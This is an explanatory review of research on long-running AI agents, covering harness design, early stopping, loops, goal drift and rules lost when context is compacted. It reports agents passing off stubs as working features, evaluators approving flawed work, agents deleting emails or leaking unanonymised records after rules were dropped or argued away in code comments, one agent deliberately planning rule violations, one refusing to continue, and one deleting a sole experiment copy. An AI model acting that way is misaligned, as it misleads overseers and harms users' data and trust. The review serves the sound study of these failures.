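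Anthropic's next harness used three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it done, and one sprint had 27.

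The engineer compared this harness with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a program with playable games, at more than 20 times the cost.

Opus 4.6 came out while the engineer was trying to simplify the harness. Cutting many parts at once had made the results worse without showing which parts mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time.

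| Part of the harness | Problem it addressed | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Wrapping up near the context limit | Dropped | Not used |
| Sprints | Losing coherence in a long build | Kept | Dropped |
| Evaluator | Overrating unfinished work | Checked every sprint | Checked at the end |
| Planner | Attempting too little | Kept | Kept |

The planner stayed because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. This kind of early stopping is hard to notice, because an agent that sets itself a small task can truthfully report that it finished.

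With the simpler harness, Opus 4.6 built a music studio that runs in a web browser. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. But the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and that the synthesiser and drum machine had no control panels. The specification had explicitly called for the missing controls. In the second round, the evaluator found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

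Opus 4.6 still passed off stubs as working features, but the engineer thinks the problem had moved to harder work. Opus 4.6 could often do alone the tasks that had needed the evaluator's checks with Opus 4.5, though the evaluator still helped with the most difficult parts. This is one engineer's judgement from a small number of builds, without a count of stubs per run for either model.

When asked to assess their own finished work, the agents also tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it mediocre. This was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. A separate evaluator didn't solve the problem at first, because it was also Claude. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times to make it strict enough, but found this much easier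 than making the generator critical of its own work.

Anthropic has since turned the idea into a feature of its hosted agents. Bhat and He describe a grader that checks an agent's work against the developer's criteria and sends back work that falls short, until the work passes or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The existence of this feature in 2026 suggests that agents still can't be trusted to grade their own work, although a developer might sensibly want an independent check on a reliable agent too.

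### Early stopping on longer tasks

Agents still stopped early after context anxiety disappeared. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) tested five 2026 models on 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, such as booking shipments, publishing documents and scheduling a factory. The tasks ranged from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, measured by how many tokens a simple rule-based program exchanged with its tools to complete each one. Each agent could make more tool calls than that program had needed, which left room for mistakes.

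Liu and colleagues then looked for failed runs in which an agent submitted a final answer with less than a quarter of its goals complete and more than half of its tool calls unused.

| Size of task, in tokens | Share of failed final answers | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 256,000 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 1 million | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The last column matters more because it is a rate per run. Agents stopped early in 5 of 1,050 runs on the smallest tasks and 381 of 1,050 on the largest, about a 76-fold increase.

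In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to publish 81 pages. It published 11, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls, and submitted its final answer. When the harness sent a neutral message asking for confirmation, the model submitted a final answer again. Context anxiety is an unlikely explanation because the context window was less than half full. The harness compacts the history at 200,000 tokens in a window of 480,000, and it had not yet done so.

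Other models behaved very differently under the same conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the worst at persisting. When it failed one of the largest tasks by submitting a final answer, it had typically completed about 1% of the goals and left 96% of its tool calls unused. Grok 4.6 kept going, and in one of the largest shipping tasks it completed all 256 bookings after 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which returned errors. It succeeded at 52.4% of the largest tasks, compared with 8.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So some new models persist on long tasks, while others still quit early.

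The harness also made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, its success rate rose from 18% to 84%. They changed the tool interface, the handling of context and the route to the model together, so they can't say which change helped. The gain is limited evidence about early stopping, because in the original harness GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed at least 86% of the goals on average in finance tasks of every size. Codex probably helped mostly by getting the model to finish nearly complete jobs, rather than by keeping it from quitting near the start.

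*SkillHorizon* tests five recent models and doesn't compare successive models from one laboratory, so it can't show whether early stopping is shrinking. Older models might have done worse. The study shows only that early stopping still occurs in recent models, and that for some of them it begins at a length that shorter benchmarks don't reach.

### Repeating a plan that has failed

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when agents don't abandon a plan. They put five models from 2025 into small worlds with hidden rules, which the models had to discover by experiment. In one world, the agent walks around a 10-by-10 grid of lettered squares and has to work out how each letter changes its score or energy.

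After reading the logs, Luo and colleagues named "in-context locking" as one of two root causes of failure. An agent settles on an early assumption or habit, then keeps to a narrow range of familiar actions. Some models also submitted their answers too soon. When Luo and colleagues let the agents decide when to stop, DeepSeek-V3's average number of tool calls in a genetics experiment fell from 71 to 12. Its score rose slightly, so most of the extra calls had apparently been useless.

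The numerical evidence for locking comes from GLM-4.5, one of the five models. Its median entropy fell as its runs went on, then rose a little when it wrote its final answer. Entropy (H = −Σ p log₂ p) measures how spread out a model's probabilities are for the next token. For example, it is 2 bits if four tokens each have a 25% chance, but about 0.24 bits if one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each.

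That is consistent with locking but doesn't establish it. An agent that has correctly worked out a rule also becomes more certain of what to write next, and tool calls in a fixed format are easy to predict after the first few. Counting the different actions the agent tried would be a more direct test.

Locking may simply be imitation. A language model continues the text in its prompt, so thirty similar attempts in the history could make a thirty-first more likely. A remedy from Luo and colleagues, almost the same as Anthropic's context reset, is consistent with this. When the history nears the context limit, their harness deletes everything except the system prompt and tells the agent to read its own notes. Luo and colleagues report that this let GLM-4.5 make better use of extra steps, which often hadn't helped before.

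In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count loops more directly, in newer models as well as small open ones. They define a loop as repeating an earlier tool call with identical arguments and getting the same result. On CodeGym, a collection of tasks that take many tool calls, the small model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history and in 57.3% when the harness compacted the history at 4,096 tokens.

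To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 compacted histories and either kept or deleted the record of the last completed call. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Forgetting is therefore a strong cause of repetition, but it isn't the only one, because in a quarter of the compacted runs the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word.

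Larger models also loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least of the three Gemini models that Chen and colleagues ran with the full history, but its loop rate rose 2.9-fold with compaction. In runs with compaction, it failed 48% of those with a loop and 12% of those without. Loops may not have caused all the extra failures, because a hard task can make an agent both repeat itself and fail.

Forbidding repetition did little. When a harness refused duplicate calls, Qwen3-8B still proposed them in about 70% of tasks, as often as before. Chen and colleagues reduced looping more through training. They paired each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the one that broke the loop. The loop rate under compaction fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. But the success rate barely moved, from 25.1% to 25.9%,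 so the model wasted fewer steps without finding better plans. The larger Qwen3-32B gained more from the same training, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%.

So engineers can train much of this habit out of a model without changing its basic design. It is less clear whether ordinary progress between generations also reduces the habit, because neither study compares successive models in the same family.

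### Knowing when to leave

Successive models can be compared through the Pokémon runs, though mostly from viewers' impressions. Opus 4.5 lost time by staying too long. It spent weeks in the Silph Co. building, and it found the tree blocking the fourth gym only after giving up and coming back.

Opus 4.7, and probably Opus 4.6, noticed sooner that an approach wasn't working. This helped inside puzzles, where the model tried another tactic. But Opus 4.7 also left whole dungeons as soon as they became difficult. For example, it left Rock Tunnel to get a move that lights up dark caves, which it didn't need because the harness highlighted the walkable squares. One viewer thought it would have saved time by staying.

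It also moved back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time, and spent many steps travelling. One viewer plotted the step data and found that Opus 4.7 was more likely than earlier models to do other tasks between entering a dungeon and leaving it for good. But another viewer thought Opus 4.7 was slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6, so the trend across models isn't simple.

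Digging out of a cave set the models back much more. When earlier Claude models did this in Victory Road, it reset the boulder puzzles they had already solved, and their poor notes made it slow to solve them again.

Opus 4.7 avoided this largely by accident. When it found the item that teaches the move, none of its Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room for others. One viewer thought digging would have delayed the run rather than ended it, because the model had written down good solutions and could repeat them quickly. If so, the newer model was safer partly because it lost less progress when it gave up.

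The same applies to writing code, where an agent can save a working version before trying something else. *EdgeBench* (2026) studied five models on long tasks in which they could submit work and learn from the feedback. The stronger agents first built something good enough to submit, then kept their best version, made focused changes and undid those that failed. The weaker ones more often kept exploring a direction after the feedback had ruled it out. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best results, although it submitted less often than GPT-5.5. The study links better models with better recovery from failed plans, but the models are from roughly the same period. It also doesn't separate the ability to recover from general skill.

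*Termination Lag* (2026) finds that some coding agents often solve a task early but keep working, and it cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. In these cases, the agent doesn't know it has already solved the task.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) estimates how much an agent could save by stopping once its own tests pass. With perfect hindsight, Qwen3.6-27B could have cut its costs by 57% in one harness and 25% in another without losing quality. Models that rarely saw their tests pass could have saved at most 5%. For them the harder decision is whether to give up early, which the paper treats as the larger open problem. An agent has no test for whether a run will fail, so it has to guess from the same kind of evidence that misled both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

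## Do newer models still lose sight of the goal?

Newer models seldom lose the goal, but they still lose rules that came with it. In the best-known test of goal drift, models from 2025 kept to a goal that a model from 2024 abandoned under the same conditions. But when a harness compacts an agent's history, it can completely remove what the user told the agent not to do, and the agent can keep working towards the right goal without those rules.

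In the invented building, suppose the user also told the agent not to open sealed boxes. An agent that forgets the goal, like the one that started sorting the shelves after a compaction, no longer has anything about the ledger in its context. An agent whose goal is replaced still has the instruction in its context but follows something else, perhaps a clerk's note asking for help with the shelves, or a sub-goal such as drawing a complete floor plan. An agent that drops a constraint brings the right ledger to the front desk but opens thirty sealed boxes to find it. This last failure is the hardest to notice because the agent completes the task.

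A harness can largely prevent an agent from simply forgetting its goal by including the goal in the prompt at every step. Opus 4.5 was still trying to finish Pokémon Red after 230,000 steps, long after viewers had concluded that the run would fail.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether a goal can be replaced by putting models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, which represented one trading quarter, the model received news and prices and could trade stocks. Some stocks served the goal and the rest served a rival goal, such as maximising profit, so the model's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

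The main drift score is the share of its budget that the model puts into the right stocks in a calm baseline run, minus the share in the test run. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. Each score averages 20 pairs of runs.

In one version, the model received emails from unhappy investors and news that competitors were doing better, but never an instruction to change its goal. All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding a few sentences that told the model this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

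The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most under the short, plain prompt with the profit goal. The emails caused the most drift when they appealed to helpfulness or avoiding harm. A model that buys cleaner stocks after an email about polluted groundwater may understand its instructions but have read that prompt as leaving room to act on the email. This would explain why the longer prompt helped so much.

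Another version tested whether a sub-goal could replace the original goal. The model had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 such steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Its only failure was not selling a small part of what it already held in the hardest conditions.

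To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not enough to cause it. When they replaced the model's own earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such messages. They concluded that the models were mostly matching the pattern of their own past behaviour, like an agent that repeats a tool call because its history is full of that call. They call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

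They also advised against using the test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high score showed that the environment was too simple to measure drift in models like it.

### The same fund, later models

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran a harder version of the test on later models. It tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 steps of pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted by more than minor fluctuations. The system prompt was more explicit than the original, which by itself makes the test easier, but GPT-4o mini drifted even with that prompt. The improvement between generations is therefore probably real, though it appears on a test that one 2024 model had nearly passed.

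In the harder version, GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal. A later model then took over for 10 steps with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

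When the inherited history also included a switch of goals, most models spent new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. This may partly be a misunderstanding, since GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't specify whether existing holdings counted as part of the budget, but not when it did.

A long-running agent often inherits a history like this from a cheaper model, a handoff file, or its own earlier poor work. How much the inherited drift matters depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put a queue of patients in order, every later model except Qwen3-235B recovered well from GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure. Each result rests on only five or ten runs, and none of the models dates from 2026.

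*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents also drop instructions under pressure. The test harness put a rule in the system prompt and gave the agent twelve coding requests in a row, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. One rule told the agent to favour speed and skip an extra security check. GPT-5 mini followed it in all ten runs at the first request but broke it in all ten by the ninth. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke rules that protected security or privacy. But after complaints in the comments about lost accuracy, Grok Code Fast 1 violated its instructions by sending out user records without anonymising them.

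A second language model read the logs and found that GPT-5 mini had explicitly planned its violations of the speed rule, so it had not forgotten the rule. Its training seems to have taught it that security matters more, and the comments gave it a reason to act on that. Some employers would be glad to have an agent that won't skip a security check. But anyone who can edit the files could add similar comments to steer the agent away from its goal. Greater ability might not remove this weakness, because it depends on what the model values.

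### Rules that vanish in a summary

Compaction can make an agent lose a rule that nobody has challenged. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them after compaction and a neutral message such as "continue".

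The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, which included 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. The agent broke the rule in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost it, compared with 8% of those where the summary had kept it. When the user's next message repeated the rule, violations fell to 13 sessions. In one session the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam, and repeating the rule may not undo a change like that.

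*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar split in seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its full context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. Chen had three other models judge whether the rule was still present in 81 of the compacted histories. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the cases where the judges found it missing and in none where they found it present.

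Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. With summaries by GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, every agent broke the rules in 7% to 13% of cases. When GLM-5.1 itself acted on summaries by a DeepSeek model, it broke them in 53%. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as handing over a private key. The 30% rate is probably higher than most users would see, because Chen made the summaries very short. As the length limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

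*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. In one of its benchmarks, an agent has up to six hours to rebuild a program from scratch. The task prompt forbids copying the original, forbids using the internet and requires an original implementation. After each compaction, a judge model checked which of the three rules the summary still contained.

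| Model | Rules missing from the average summary, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |

The models had explicit instructions from the harness to keep constraints that should persist. On average across the models, the first summary of a run was missing 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, and nothing restores a rule once a summary has dropped it.

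OpenAI's newer model lost about a third fewer rules than its older one. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with larger context windows had more training in continuing after a compaction. But the table may exaggerate the differences. A model whose history fills quickly compacts more often, so more of its summaries come after earlier ones have already lost the rules.

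Agents don't always break the rules they lose. Some agents in these runs cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why. For the two models in the table with the largest context windows, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, scores hardly depended on how often the harness compacted. That is reassuring about the work itself, but it also means that scoring only the finished program won't reveal the missing rules.

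The same study checked 269 instructions that people gave in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can recover a requested feature from the code it has already written, but it can't tell from the files that the user wanted one folder left untouched.

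In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of constraints, far below 81%. They inserted each constraint into a long conversation about other things, often stitched together from unrelated sessions, and mostly used small open models to write the summaries. The 81% figure is a better guide for people who use leading coding agents. Even at that rate, more than a third of prohibitions disappear at a single compaction.

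Engineers can fix much of this in the harness. Chen had the harness copy the rule, about 47 tokens, back into the context after every compaction, and violations fell to zero. Rules in the system message didn't need to be copied back, because the harness didn't compact that message. When the same rules were given as a user's standing instruction, the violation rate was 50 percentage points higher after compaction.

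That result counts against a popular version of the worry. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026) warns companies that rules in a system prompt drop out of an agent's active memory after several days and that larger context windows won't help, but offers no data. Rules in the system prompt are among the safer kinds, as long as the harness resends the prompt at every step. Rules are most at risk when a user adds them halfway through the work, or when the agent reads them only once, in a file.

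### Rules that fade in plain view

Agents follow some rules less often as a session goes on, even though the rules are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had agents read a file of eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging session. Three required something, such as giving the incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Mistral Large 3 always gave the incident number, but it avoided bullet points in 73% of its responses at turn 5 and in only 33% at turn 16.

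This may happen because each response containing a required phrase, such as the incident number, leaves a reminder of the rule in the history, while a response without bullet points doesn't show that a rule forbade them. This explanation would fit the pattern-matching in the trading test, though Gamage attributes the decay to attention spread over a growing context.

Not every model showed the effect. Gamage had rule-by-rule data for four of the twelve models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules. Many of the others, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are at least a year old. Models may also follow a ban on bullet points less strictly than a ban on leaking passwords, a comparison Gamage leaves to a later experiment. Chen's agents never broke a visible rule about email or spending, though their contexts were shorter.

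A model that recalls a rule correctly may still break it in its next response, so asking the agent whether it remembers its rules would be a poor check. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) separates recall from compliance for this reason.

The Stroop test is a classic psychological test of the ability to keep following an instruction against a strong habit. A person sees colour words printed in mismatched ink and has to name the ink, so for the word "red" in blue ink, the right answer is "blue". People stay accurate even on long lists. Gazeta.ru reports that in a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, GPT-4o got 91% right with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate up to twenty words and then fell to 24%.

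The researchers think the models lose the instruction and fall back on reading words, which training has taught them best. An earlier preprint, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), attributes the failure to the architecture. Recognising the task doesn't seem to help. According to the press release *AI fails classic attention test*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop test from the picture alone and still got only seven of ten words right.

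The researchers also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, on a smaller sample. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* reports that they found only "slight" improvements. This is some evidence that the problem persisted for one model generation, but those models are now more than a year old.

The Stroop test is also weak evidence about long-running agents because it is a single prompt with a single picture. It involves no tools, notes or compactions, and the instruction never leaves the context. In a list of forty words, a model can also lose its place, which would look like ignoring the ink colour. An agent that can run code could sample the colour of the pixels instead.

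### Five hundred days in business

A simulated business tests whether an agent can pursue one aim through hundreds of decisions. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, a model manages a vending machine. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that even capable models can fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Its scores should be interpreted with care because a language model plays the supplier, so an agent can do well by making promises that a real supplier wouldn't believe.

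*CEO-Bench*, from researchers at Princeton University, avoids this with fixed rules. In the test, described in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It pays costs immediately but receives income weeks later, and it has to infer how satisfied its customers are. The score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run stops.

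| Agent | Cash at the end of its best run |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million |
| Simple program with no language model | $15.76 million |
| The other eleven models | No more than the $1 million they started with |

The simple program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. It can't lose sight of its goal because the goal is built into its rules. Its designers knew how the simulation worked, which probably helped them choose those rules. The researchers estimated that an agent could earn at most roughly $2.2 billion, so even Fable 5 fell far short of the maximum.

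The poor results probably come from running the company badly rather than from losing sight of the goal. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its full length, only GPT-5.5 made a profit. If the models had been losing track of the goal over the months, most of them should have done better in the shorter run.

Opus 4.7 came closest to replacing its goal, which was to finish with the most money. It responded to most setbacks by cutting costs and protecting its cash, so it survived to the end without making a profit. It acted as if staying solvent were the whole aim rather than a means to it. But bankruptcy ends the run, so this may have been ordinary caution.

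Its successor, Opus 4.8, kept trying new strategies as conditions changed and wrote a simulation of its customers to forecast its cash. This suggests progress between consecutive models, but the evidence is one good run. Only Fable 5 finished above its starting capital more than once. In those runs, Opus 4.8 answered some requests in Fable 5's place, and a third run ended early because Fable 5 refused to continue. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

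### The Gold Teeth

Keeping track of a goal also means noticing what it will require later. Opus 4.5 left the Gold Teeth behind in the Safari Zone. The player trades them to the park's warden for the move Strength, which is needed to push the boulders in Victory Road and finish the game. Opus 4.5 realised its mistake only after clearing the mansion on Cinnabar Island.

Opus 4.5 still had the goal but had not worked backwards from it. Its recovery was an advance, since many earlier models would probably never have worked out what they were missing. Viewers reported better foresight from Opus 4.7, but this is only an impression, and a model that remembers more of the game from guides would also seem to plan further ahead.

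## Do failure counts across many tasks show the same pattern?

Like the game record, failure counts over thousands of runs show that newer models do better, but they give little evidence about which of the five failure types shrank. Only one of the large studies compares successive models from one developer, and it measures damage to documents rather than types of failure. The studies that sort failures into types mostly cover models from about the same time. They also count many failures that the five types hardly describe, mainly bad plans and faulty commands.

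### Planning errors on longer tasks

HORIZON, the benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, lengthens short tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several tasks into one. For the web and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini solved every time, so the added length was the most likely cause of any failure on the longer versions. The other two domains were database queries and a simulated pair of robot arms.

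GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. A language model acting as judge sorted the failures into seven categories:

- *Environment*: the agent misses a change or an error, and carries on as if a refused command had worked.
- *Instruction*: it misreads the task or follows only part of it.
- *False assumption*: it treats a guess as fact, such as a made-up email address typed into a form.
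- *Planning error*: it chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order, and deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete.
- *Catastrophic forgetting*: it ignores an earlier constraint that is still in its context.
- *Memory limitation*: it loses information that no longer fits in its context.
- *History error accumulation*: it builds on its own earlier mistake.

To check the labels, two experts independently sorted 40 failed runs and agreed with a κ of 0.61. The judge's agreement with one human annotator, also on 40 runs, was 0.84. These are small samples for checking 1,995 labels, and the boundaries between categories are unclear. In one published run, the agent found the total it had to report, $365.42, but said it would visit the Video Games page before reporting it. It then kept browsing until it reached the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues classify this as history error accumulation,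 but it could just as well be classified as an abandoned plan.

GPT-5-mini's success rate with the robot arms fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 7% on the longest, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%. Independent errors on each subtask can't easily explain a drop this steep. An agent with a 93% chance of success on each subtask would still complete ten in a row nearly half the time.

Wang and colleagues also claim that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen. This is hard to check because they report the mix of failures by domain and by model, but not by task length. Their counts don't support their conclusion that catastrophic forgetting is a dominant bottleneck. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together make up 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures, but memory limitation alone makes up 18.3%. Catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions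 therefore make up 2.5% combined, and 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. History error accumulation appears in only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and nowhere else.

Turning the shares into rates per run gives a better test of the claim that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,718 | 1,414 |
| Failed runs | 1,145 | 850 |
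| Planning errors, share of failed runs | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Planning errors per 100 runs | 43 | 28 |
| Memory limitation, share of failed runs | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Memory limitation per 100 runs | 12 | 1 |

Memory limitation was about nine times as common per run in one model as in the other, and planning errors were about one and a half times as common. All the labelled database and robot runs came from GPT-5-mini, but leaving them out barely changes the comparison. So the failures that Wang and colleagues expect to persist in better models varied a great deal between two models released within a few months of each other. That doesn't prove that the next generation would have fewer of them, but it makes it less plausible that they are a fixed limit.

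The two models' similar success rates on the longest tasks also aren't strong evidence for a fixed limit, because success rates would converge on any test hard enough to defeat both models. Newer models don't always converge. For example, there is a wide gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the largest *SkillHorizon* tasks.

The two models come from one generation, and neither was its developer's strongest. One chart attributes the same figures to the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the text consistently names the newer pair. Wang and colleagues may well be right that plan checks and better memory in the harness would help, but better models could help too.

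### The mistake that sinks a run

The most common mistake in a log is often caused by a rarer one. For example, if an agent wrongly assumes that a program is installed, its next ten commands might fail. Counting mistakes would make the failed commands look like the main problem, but correcting the assumption would have prevented them.

Rahman and colleagues found this pattern in 6,967 mistakes from software engineering and computer use tasks. Faulty actions made up nearly half of all mistakes but 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. The most common category was a flawed strategy, meaning an approach that could not have solved the task.

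Many faulty actions are still root faults rather than symptoms. Multiplying each family's number of mistakes by its share of root faults puts about 1,100 of the roughly 3,200 root faults in the action family, more than in any other. A model that planned perfectly but typed commands as badly as before would still start many problems.

First mistakes matter because agents often fail to undo them. Of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake, 69.5% never solved the task. In 38.5%, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice had usually been prompted by an error message, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. This resembles the locking that Luo and colleagues described in *UltraHorizon*, though a bad first step can also do damage that later effort can't repair.

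The step labels allow a simple calculation of how much recovery matters. In computer use, an agent's next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Call these chances a and b, and let w be the share of all steps that are wrong. Over a long run, about as many steps turn from correct to wrong as turn back, so:

(1 − w) × a = w × (1 − b), which gives w = a / (a + 1 − b)

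With these numbers, w is about 11%. The annotators marked 6,257 of 57,622 steps (10.9%) as wrong, so the formula fits well even though it uses only the previous step. Halving the chance of a fresh mistake would cut the share of wrong steps to about 6%, and halving the chance of staying wrong would cut it to about 7%. A newer model could therefore improve almost as much by recovering sooner as by making fewer fresh mistakes.

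Recovery seems to depend heavily on the feedback agents get from their environment. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of those tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Within each domain, noticing the mistake changed the recovery rate by at most two percentage points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between domains to software tests, which reveal a fault and then confirm its repair. The software tasks may also have been easier, but if the tests are responsible, people who deploy agents can reduce this kind of failure by adding better checks.

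Focusing on the first mistake also leaves out many runs. The annotators found no decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, and another 343 runs solved the task despite a mistake.

Agents can also do damage in runs that count as solved. In one such run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, 75% of them irreversible. Annotators had labeled 54% of these as correct steps. The two judges' counts of solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, so the true rate is uncertain.

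Having people locate the mistakes was probably worth the extra work. When Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in coding and computer-use runs, none found the exact step in more than a third of the runs. Wang and colleagues' judge had an easier task, naming only the type of failure, but its labels still depended on its reading of very long logs.

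Models can apparently be trained to locate mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the annotated runs. When Scout picked the best of several attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 reached 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The agents did not change, so a separate checker can remove some failures without a better agent.

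The study gives no failure counts by model, so it can't show whether stronger agents made fewer mistakes or different ones. The five models used for its coding and computer-use runs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, again belong to roughly one generation.

### Stronger and weaker models on the same tasks

Three sizes of one model family would give a cleaner comparison, because models in a family usually share much of their training. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed about 10,000 runs on four benchmarks of tool use and multi-step tasks. The seven models were Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and a Llama model. The paper sorted failures into three groups: choosing or carrying out the wrong action, failing to monitor progress, and misjudging the outcome.

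They report that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, but a pattern can recur in every model while becoming much rarer in the stronger ones. The useful comparison would be the number of monitoring failures per run at each of the three model sizes. Even that would be limited, because the largest of the three is tiny by 2026 standards and size is only one of the things that change between generations.

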